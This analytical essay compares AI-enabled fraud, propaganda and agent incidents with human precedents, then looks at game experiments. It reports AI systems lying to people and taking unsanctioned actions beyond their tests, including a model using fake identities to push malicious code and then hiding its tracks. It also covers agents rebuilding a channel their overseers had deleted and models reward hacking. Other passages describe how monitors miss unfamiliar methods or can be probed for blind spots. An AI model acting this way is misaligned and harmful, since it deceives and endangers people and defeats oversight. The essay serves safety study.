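No AI system has tried to conquer an empire or overthrow a government, so no AI case compares directly with Cortés or the Chilean officers. But criminals and governments have used AI for fraud and propaganda for several years, and in 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations without being asked to. AI companies, police and government testers have published accounts of both, which we can compare with what people did before.

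### Familiar frauds with fewer people

In June 2025 OpenAI described a scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT. They offered people high pay for trivial work, such as liking social media posts, and later pressed them to hand over their own money. OpenAI divides such scams into a cold contact, an effort to excite or frighten the target, and a demand for money. Swindlers worked this way long before computers. ChatGPT mainly helped the scammers write messages in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole, a range of languages that few gangs could hire people to cover.

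By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. It concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not getting new offensive abilities from its models. Google's security researchers had reached much the same view in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which covers government-backed hackers who used the company's Gemini models for research, translation and fixing code. In November 2025 they reported malicious programs that queried a language model while running, in one case during a Russian operation against Ukraine. The technique was new, but the attackers used it to steal information, as spies have long done.

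AI also reduces the number of skilled people a crime requires. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding ransoms of more than $500,000. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much to ask for, work that would normally have needed a team. In the same report, Anthropic described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies, with their wages going to the regime. North Korea had run this scheme for years, but it had needed workers with long training in programming and English. Some of the new workers apparently couldn't program or communicate in English without Claude.

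These cases support the idea that a shortage of capable helpers has limited criminals, and that AI can relax that limit. They don't show that AI could operate without people, because a person still chose the crime and collected the money.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of nearly $21 billion. About 22,000 of the complaints (roughly 2 percent) mentioned AI, and these accounted for about $893 million of the losses (roughly 4 percent). The average loss in these cases was about twice the overall average, but this may reflect the type of fraud, since investment scams cost victims far more than most others. The count of AI-related complaints is unreliable because victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a message.

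People have stolen far more than this total without AI. Bernard Madoff, the New York financier whose investment fund collapsed in 2008, cost his clients about $17.5 billion of the money they had put in, roughly twenty times the losses in all these complaints together. The largest well-documented theft by deepfake, a realistic imitation of a person's face or voice, was much smaller. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants, apparently senior colleagues, were fake. Fraudsters have long posed as company bosses in emails. Calling the boss on a known number is the defence against both those emails and cloned voices.

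AI can make phishing, in which a fraudulent message tempts someone to click a link, more profitable without changing the method. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent different kinds of message to 101 participants. Ordinary phishing messages got 12 percent of recipients to click, and messages that human experts had tailored to the recipient got 54 percent. Messages that an AI system had researched and written by itself also got 54 percent, but needed almost no human labour. The researchers estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

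With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the experts. But if the two really are equal, a defender who looks only at message quality will underestimate the change, because the number of victims one criminal can reach matters more.

### Propaganda and persuasion

Governments have also used AI for influence operations, which are covert attempts to shape public opinion. In June 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts and replies to them, to make it look like people were having a discussion. Paid commenters had already been staging such conversations for at least a decade.

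Anthropic found a more automated operation in 2025, a commercial service that ran more than 100 false personas for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the posts and also decided when each persona should like, share or comment on other people's posts, which a supervisor used to do. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts spread widely.

A case in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows why such operations reveal little about what an AI would do for itself. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user later asked for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign, a human plan from the start, had gone ahead without it. When an AI follows the instructions of someone who already knows how to run a fraud or a propaganda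 campaign, the result will nearly always fit a list of human methods, whatever the AI might have invented on its own.

Experiments on persuasion give the model more freedom, because it has to decide what to say to each person. In December 2025, *Science* published a study of chatbot persuasion by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and its academic partners. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

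Telling the models about a participant's background and views made little difference, usually less than one point, though many people had feared that an AI would persuade by working out each person's psychological weaknesses. Prompting a model to offer plenty of facts and evidence worked much better. When the researchers combined the settings that had persuaded people most, the model moved opinion by about 16 points on average. It made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and roughly 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with about 16 percent across the other settings.

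*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during elections in three countries. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the estimated effect of political advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The chatbots mostly used politeness and evidence, and they were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

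Giving someone more claims than they have time to check is an old debating trick, so the method is familiar, as it was in the frauds. The AI's advantage is in quantity, because it can produce more claims than a human debater and talk to more than one audience at a time.

The *Science* study was better suited to comparing known methods than to discovering new ones. Hackenburg and colleagues took most of the strategies they gave the models, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values, from research on human persuasion. They also trained some models to choose whichever reply was most likely to persuade, which gave those models more opportunity to find new methods. The number of checkable claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between the models and settings. Some of the rest is surely noise or differences in writing quality, but the study can't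 rule out that some comes from a means of persuasion nobody has named. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot for several minutes, which most voters would not do.

### When nobody asked for it

The best-known early example of an AI deceiving someone for its own purposes comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested the model for OpenAI, wanted to see whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit, who asked whether it was a robot. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

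News reports often left out how much the researchers had arranged. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, which could not browse by itself. The model came up with the lie itself, though a person in its position might well have told the same one. The case shows that a 2023 model could lie to get a task done, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model would have thought of hiring a worker, or found one, without help.

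In July 2026 a model went much further without such help. AISI was testing how well several models could attack computers in a simulated network to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead tried to insert malicious code into a real, public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

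AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

AISI's researchers had made this conduct easier by deliberately giving the models internet access and switching off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) explains that some of the instructions also mistakenly said the intended route was off limits, which left the model little or no chance of solving the task within the rules. But AISI notes that the model sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had suggested the software project, the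 fake identities or the lies, which makes the incident much stronger evidence than the TaskRabbit case.

### A human precedent for the attack

The nearest human precedent is the attack on XZ Utils, a free file-compression tool that much of the internet's infrastructure relies on. This comparison is the author's, not AISI's. From 2021 someone calling themselves Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project. In 2022 other accounts, which investigators believe were fake, complained that its overworked volunteer maintainer was too slow and should bring in help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in early 2024, hid code in the tool that would have given the attacker secret access to many computers. Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that some logins took about half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

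| | XZ Utils, 2021–24 | Mythos 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Secret access to many computers | A piece of data in a test |
| Winning trust | More than two years of useful work | A few days at most |
| Fake accounts | Pressed the maintainer to share control | Pressed the maintainer to accept the code |
| When problems appeared | Blamed an unrelated software fault | Edited earlier activity to look harmless |
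| Furthest point reached | Test versions of several operating systems | A proposed change that nobody accepted |

Both attackers tried to get malicious code into trusted software by using fake personas to pressure a volunteer. Mythos 5 was far less patient and less successful. A defender who had studied the XZ Utils attack would have known what to look for, but ordinary caution was enough. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

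As in the blackmail experiment, the model may have been following a familiar story, since it probably read about XZ Utils in training, or it may have been searching for anything that might work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that the model turned to the software project only after the permitted approaches had failed, which gives some support to the search explanation. But a model can search among options it has read about, and this one stopped at an option that people had already tried.

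Two parts of the incident have no counterpart in XZ Utils. Mythos 5 planted hidden instructions for other AI systems that might read and follow them. One Mythos 5 agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used those accounts. Spies have left material for one another in agreed hiding places for centuries, so the method has a human precedent, but these agents had agreed on nothing beforehand. They are an early and clumsy example of a group that does not need to recruit its members. An agent could leave help for strangers and reasonably expect them to use it, because they were working on the same problem and some were copies of the same model.

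AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". It was new for an AI system to do this to real people without prompting, but most of the behaviour would have been familiar to a defender with a list of human methods.

### Attacking people it believed were real

AISI and Anthropic both wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real people. In its reasoning, the model often described them as characters in the exercise. If it had sincerely and reasonably believed this, the incident would be closer to an accident than to deliberate wrongdoing.

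*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model carry on or asked it directly about the situation.

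With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. When the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 statements. After they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

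Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions because they let it continue rather than because the evidence supported them. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use them. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. People deceive themselves in much the same way, so even this failure has human precedents. Motivated reasoning creates a practical problem for monitoring, because an AI system that checks another model's reasoning may accept the same bad excuse.

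To see how common such attacks were, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. None of the other six exceeded 8 percent. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its samples it wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The researchers built the challenges around the kind of attack that AISI had already seen, so the scores, like the blackmail rates, don't measure other kinds of attack.

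Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2 percent of its samples, and its successors did so much more often.

Other incidents in 2026 involved familiar methods. Anthropic recounts that after a volunteer rejected code from an agent built with OpenClaw, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind. Scientific American reports that a Meta model exploited a weakness at another company after a testing error gave it internet access. It also describes agents at one company that had been collaborating through a shared board. After the company deleted the board and revoked their credentials, the agents built another by a different method and kept collaborating.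 Arbital predicts this pattern when people block one strategy at a time, and in this case the strategy relied on a harmless-looking noticeboard that was not on a list of attacks.

### What investigators can catch

The methods in nearly all of these cases have precedents, but that is partly because of how investigators find the cases. AI companies look for accounts that resemble those of known criminals, and victims report only what they recognise as crimes. AISI discovered the Mythos 5 incident because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, which is a standard sign of an intrusion. An AI that pursued its goal without setting off any standard alarm would probably not have appeared in a report.

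The published record can greatly understate how often operations use unfamiliar methods. Suppose 950 of 1,000 operations use familiar methods and 50 use unfamiliar ones. If investigators catch 40 percent of the familiar operations but only 4 percent of the unfamiliar ones, they will find 380 familiar operations and 2 unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar methods would then make up about 0.5 percent of recorded cases, although their true share was 5 percent. Researchers can't correct the published record for this because nobody knows the real detection rates.

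Searching more transcripts reveals only the kinds of incident the search is designed to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as serious. This is good evidence that few similar break-ins remain undiscovered in those transcripts, but the scan could not have found harmful behavior that didn't involve internet access. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that in the year's various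 testing incidents "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

Collections of surprising AI behaviour have the opposite bias. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 accounts of AI systems doing things their developers didn't expect, and mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the accounts had not been published before. They show that unexpected solutions are common enough for many laboratories to have a story about one, but because they were chosen for being surprising, they can't show what share of AI behaviour is surprising.

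More capable models may also behave differently from the ones in these reports. When Mythos 5 held back from an attack in the simulated challenges, it did so mainly because of practical obstacles, such as failing to set up an account, and not because it judged the attack to be wrong. A more capable model with the same inclinations would get past more of those obstacles. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempted attacks rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's, it fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, so greater capability does not always bring more attacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limit of its safety case, the possibility that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as the models grow. If that happened, defenders would get little warning from a record of clumsy,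 recognisable attacks by earlier models.

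## Experiments in games and simulated tasks

Most of the AI systems in the fraud and propaganda cases carried out plans that people had already made, so they had little chance to invent anything. In a game or simulation, researchers can let a program search freely for whatever wins, then compare the result with what people have done. The board game Go suits this especially well because its players have kept records for centuries. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyses 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024.

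### Learning by self-play

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. In self-play, its opponent is a copy of itself. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, repeated four steps:

1. A neural network, which starts with random settings, looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
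2. A search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and the program plays a move that the search favours.
3. When the game ends, the program stores each position together with the search's preferences and the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict those preferences and results more closely, and the improved network plays the next games.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's initial output, so the network can learn from the search in every round. The opponent improves at the same pace. Nothing in this loop rewards the program for playing as people do.

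An earlier version, AlphaGo, studied human games before playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, which presses down on an opposing stone from diagonally above. Go teachers tell pupils to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver of DeepMind recalled that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

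*Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) reports an estimated chance of about one in ten thousand that a human professional would have played the move. But professionals make a great many moves, and if each of 5.8 million positions offered one such move, they would choose it about 580 times. The shoulder hit was a standard method, and only its height on the board was strange. Within months, professionals were trying early fifth-line moves too.

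AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, by playing about 29 million games against itself over 40 days. Silver described how it first discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many generations, then later dropped some of them for its own variations, which professionals now study. Someone who compared its play with human play partway through training would have found a close match, but would have been wrong to expect that match to last. Similarly, even if the early models in a series of AIs use only familiar methods, later ones could use unfamiliar ones.

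A program can also depart from human choices without having found anything that people missed. *WallZero* (2026) describes a program for WallGo, a board game from the television show *The Devil's Plan*. One version of the game starts with four stones in fixed places. When the program could choose its own opening, it gave almost no probability to any of those places. The fixed stones make the starting position more even, whereas the program was playing to win, so the difference reflects different aims as well as different skill.

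### Moves that experts had rejected

In January 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. It had learned its basic strategy by playing against itself and shifting towards choices that would have won more money. Strong players at the time usually bet between a quarter of the pot (the money already at stake) and all of it. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Noam Brown, one of its creators, recalled professionals with the second-best possible hand sitting for five minutes, unable to decide whether Libratus was bluffing.

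Such bets are hard to answer because the bettor can bluff almost half the time without making it profitable for the opponent to call. If the pot is 1 and a player bets *b*, the opponent must pay *b* for a chance to win 1 + *b*, so calling breaks even if the opponent wins a share *b*/(1 + 2*b*) of the time. That share is 25 percent for a bet of half the pot and 49.5 percent for a bet of 50 times the pot.

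Every player knew that the rules allowed such a bet. Experts avoided it because they associated it with bad players, who bet everything for no reason. An expert listing the possible moves would have included it, but would probably have ranked it among the least dangerous. Defenders who only have time to prepare for the most likely strategies could make the same mistake with an AI.

Diplomacy is closer to politics, since its seven players control European powers before the First World War and depend heavily on making and breaking alliances. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, which plays a version without messages, and Cicero, which plays the full game and negotiates in writing. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, described both programs to Dharna and colleagues.

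Germany is traditionally a land power in the game, but Diplodocus built fleets with it, attacked Scandinavia and left its border with France weakly defended. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because a naval Germany didn't look like a threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could build no new units. It later reconquered the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

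Zijlstra found this stunning, but it has a precedent outside the game. In 480 BC the Athenians left their city to an invading Persian army, helped defeat the Persian fleet at Salamis, and returned. A strategy missing from a game's record can therefore still appear in the history of real wars, so anyone listing known strategies has to decide how widely to search.

Zijlstra still doesn't play the full German opening, although he suspects it would improve his average result, because he hates throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. Suppose a safe plan always scores 50, while a bold one scores 100 six times in ten and 0 the rest of the time. Training for the highest average favours the bold plan, which averages 60, but many people would choose the safe one. An AI trained this way might attempt things that human plotters have considered and judged too risky, in which case a record of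 what plotters did would understate the danger. However, a misaligned AI that failed might not get a second chance, whereas a program that loses at Diplomacy starts another game.

Cicero's surprises were more familiar. Its developers had trained it to send messages that matched its plans, so it seldom lied about what it was going to do. When it was about to betray an ally, it often sent nothing, then apologised in the next round and claimed that it hadn't seen the ally's message in time. The requirement to be honest about its plans didn't rule out this false excuse. Zijlstra thinks Cicero picked it up from human games, where people often write this after a silence.

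### Finding what people had already found

Some programs discover strategies that people already know, without being shown them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When the same two play repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Dharna and colleagues recount that agents trained independently kept defecting. Agents that took account of how their opponent was learning discovered tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

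A later method, M-FOS (2022), trains an agent to shape its opponent's learning without giving it a model of the opponent. It found strategies of extortion that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson had described only in 2012. One of their examples cooperates with the following probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
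| Only the partner defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against a partner who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. It averages about 3.7 points (41/11) per round, while the partner averages about 1.9 (21/11). The extortioner's gain over the 1 point each would get if both always defected is three times the partner's. That ratio holds whatever the partner does, but the partner scores highest by always cooperating.

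Researchers had studied the iterated prisoner's dilemma for about 60 years before Press and Dyson noticed its extortion strategies. If someone had run M-FOS in 2011, before Press and Dyson published, its extortion would have counted as a machine's discovery. A list of known strategies can therefore have a large gap even when each player has only two choices per round. People have practiced extortion since ancient times, but theorists had not worked out exactly how to do it in this game.

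In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled simulated optical experiments from standard laboratory parts and looked for complex forms of entanglement, a link between the properties of separate particles. Krenn gave it two crystals that could each produce a pair of light particles with three possible linked states, and assumed that it could achieve at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later it had found a setup with 10. The parts were arranged so that nothing revealed which crystal the particles came from, which provided an extra possibility. After several days, Krenn and his supervisor realised that another group had invented the technique in the early 1990s, though nobody had connected it with this kind of problem.

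The limit of 9 came from an assumption about how the crystals would work together. That assumption failed even though the program used known physics and ordinary parts. Even Krenn, an expert, didn't know about the earlier work. A team that writes down every strategy it can think of will likewise record only part of what people already know.

### What changed in professional Go

After 2016, many players copied AlphaGo. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), from DeepMind, reports that players of all levels tried new moves and re-evaluated what earlier generations had taught. In May 2017 Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, faced AlphaGo and played on a corner's 3-3 point at the seventh move. According to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017), the commentary room gasped because AlphaGo was the only player known to risk that move so early. But Go Seigen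 had opened a famous game on a 3-3 point in 1933. Whether Ke Jie's move was new depends on whether we describe it only by its place on the board or also by the stones already played.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how professional Go play changed across more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. They studied the first 60 moves of each game and evaluated them with KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. They compared the player's estimated chance of winning after each human move with the chance after KataGo's best move in the same position. A move that lowered the chance by 3 percentage points relative to KataGo's move scored 97 out of 100.

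Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the data. A game that first differed at move 10 scored 50, and one that first differed at move 20 scored 40.

Move quality had been nearly flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, even though the growing stock of past games makes it harder to play something new. Shin and colleagues then compared the quality of new moves and other moves. The figures below are differences in percentage points from an ordinary move before AI.

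| | Before superhuman AI | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AI, novel moves were typically about 0.6 points worse than ordinary ones. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.1 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.1 points and ordinary ones by 0.6.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 percent of games are already unlike any earlier game by move 21. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, as if people had seen them before 2016, but this hardly changed the rise in human novelty. Players seem to have learned something general, perhaps partly that many traditional rules were wrong.

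The old record was so narrow partly because players imitate one another. Beheim describes an eighth move that grew more popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. It vanished from professional games after Go Seigen called it poor in 1996. A strategy may therefore be missing from a record only because respected people disliked it.

Beheim nevertheless finds that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in openings. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' findings, because Beheim describes an opening by its first two moves, while they looked at sequences of up to 60. The first seven moves alone can be played in more than 94 quadrillion ways. Players can keep starting in the same few places and do something new soon afterwards, so a two-move description shows less change.

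Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, distinguish the novelty of a single work from the diversity of a population's work. Individual players can depart from the past while becoming more like one another. Beheim reports that diversity in Go has recently declined, alongside a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones. Youngblood and colleagues note that this shift began before superhuman AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

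The same doubt about causes applies to *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), which measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. Professionals now keep more of the board unsettled at once, as strong programs do. The trend peaked between 2016 and 2019 but started around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues link the start to those early programs. It seems at least as likely that human players were already moving that way for their own reasons and that AlphaGo sped them up.

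### When people can learn a machine's strategy

Nobody can observe how human Go would have developed without AlphaGo. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a simplified version of this situation with a control group. Its 1,155 participants moved through networks of nodes, choosing ten links that each won or lost them money. The best route began with several losses and led to links worth 400 points each, so people who avoided early losses never reached those links.

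The researchers divided participants into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Players in later generations could see how well five members of the previous generation had done, pick one and copy that player's moves. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other fifteen, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had learned by trial and error in less than five minutes.

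Only one of the 600 people in the human populations discovered the best strategy. In each of the 15 mixed populations, it reached at least one person in the second generation. In 9 of them, people kept using it until the end, long after the programs had gone. Most participants chose to copy the highest scorer, and about 30 to 50 percent of those in later generations of the mixed populations could explain in writing that they had to accept losses first.

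The researchers designed the networks so that people's dislike of losses would mislead them, so the figure of one in 600 does not show how often people miss good strategies elsewhere. The experiment does show that a strategy can be very hard to find but easy to follow. Once people had seen the strategy, they recognised it as a form of investment, which is not a new method. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's strategy lasts among people when they would rarely find it on their own, can learn it, and can see that it works better. A misaligned AI would have good reason to stop people from learning its strategy or seeing that it works better, because defenders can add a method they understand to their list.

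Lisa Schut and colleagues taught four leading chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by self-play. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that influenced its choice of moves, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then found chess positions that illustrated each pattern. The grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, saw AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions.

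The study was small and had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. If the result holds, human experts can learn at least some of a superhuman program's knowledge from a few examples, without a verbal explanation. That is encouraging, because researchers might extract an AI's unfamiliar strategies before it used them. But the method kept only knowledge that could be taught, so the study doesn't show how much could not be.

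A Go match in 2026 gives some idea of what people can do with such knowledge. Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, received a handicap worth about 18 points against KataGo, lost the first of three games and won the other two. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in *Go Lives* that Shin got through a very complicated corner fight in the second game partly because he had memorised KataGo's answers to it. Anyone can download KataGo and study it, just as developers can study a copy of their own model. The result also depended on the handicap, and on the organisers' decision to turn off some of KataGo's settings for handicap games.

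### A weak program that beats a strong one

Surprising play doesn't require superior skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played a fixed version of KataGo repeatedly and kept whatever worked. Its training took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although an amateur could easily beat the attacker.

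The attacker wins with a trick that looks foolish. It lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones with a large ring, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the safety of ring-shaped groups and doesn't defend until it is too late. People see the danger fairly easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it to beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

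KataGo's millions of practice games had contained almost nothing like this attack, because a sensible opponent would not play that way. In a 2024 follow-up study, the researchers tested three defences, including further training against known attacks. New attackers still won 78 to 91 percent of games. Blocking one attack left similar ones available, as in Arbital's story about prohibited drugs.

This is the clearest support in any game for the claim that a clumsy AI can use a strategy that a more competent defender doesn't expect. The attacker needed a defender whose behaviour stayed the same and enough attempts to find its blind spot. A misaligned AI might also have both, for example if it could freely query an automatic monitor that gives the same answer each time.

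### Winning outside the intended game

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. In a famous early case, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but scored about 20 percent more than human players.

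Dharna and colleagues also describe an OpenAI experiment in which two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with boxes and ramps. In the first version the ground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers added a boundary, the teams learned the kinds of strategy the researchers had hoped for: the hiders barricaded themselves in, and the seekers used ramps to climb over.

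The seekers later found a strategy that no child could copy. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so a seeker could climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders used another flaw to push ramps through the outer wall, where nobody could use them.

A physical experiment went wrong in a similar way. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to create a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. To force an unusual solution, they left out the capacitors that would normally set the frequency. One circuit scored almost perfectly without generating the signal itself. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The test lasted only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signal looked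 steady enough over that time.

Bird and Layzell controlled which parts were in the circuit, but not what else was in the room. Someone trying to contain a misaligned AI by listing its connections could overlook a channel in the same way. The search found this channel only because the score happened to reward it.

In the dungeon game *NetHack*, researchers trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, using a language model's judgements of what looked like progress as an extra reward. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more often than earlier methods. When the researchers watched it play, they saw that it never left the first level. It killed and ate a monster called a yellow mould, which makes the player hallucinate, so that nearby monsters appear as other characters. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the software that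 checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle.

Earlier programs had played in the same environment without finding this. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance led their agent to explore more of the game, including its rarer features. A defence can therefore have no recorded failures only because nobody capable enough has tested it.

### Why 26 stories give no rate

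Dharna and colleagues collected these cases through an open call on social media and their professional networks, and by approaching researchers who had told them such stories before. In the call, they asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour might be unsafe, and offered a sample story as a guide to length, detail and "surprise factor". Ten of the 26 accounts came from published sources and interviews.

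Calculating a rate from these stories would require knowing how many experiments produced none. Twenty-six surprises would be about one in 400 if the researchers had run 10,000 experiments, or about one in 40,000 if they had run a million. Contributors also report only the exploits they noticed and understood, so the stories leave out hacks that still look like successes in published results.

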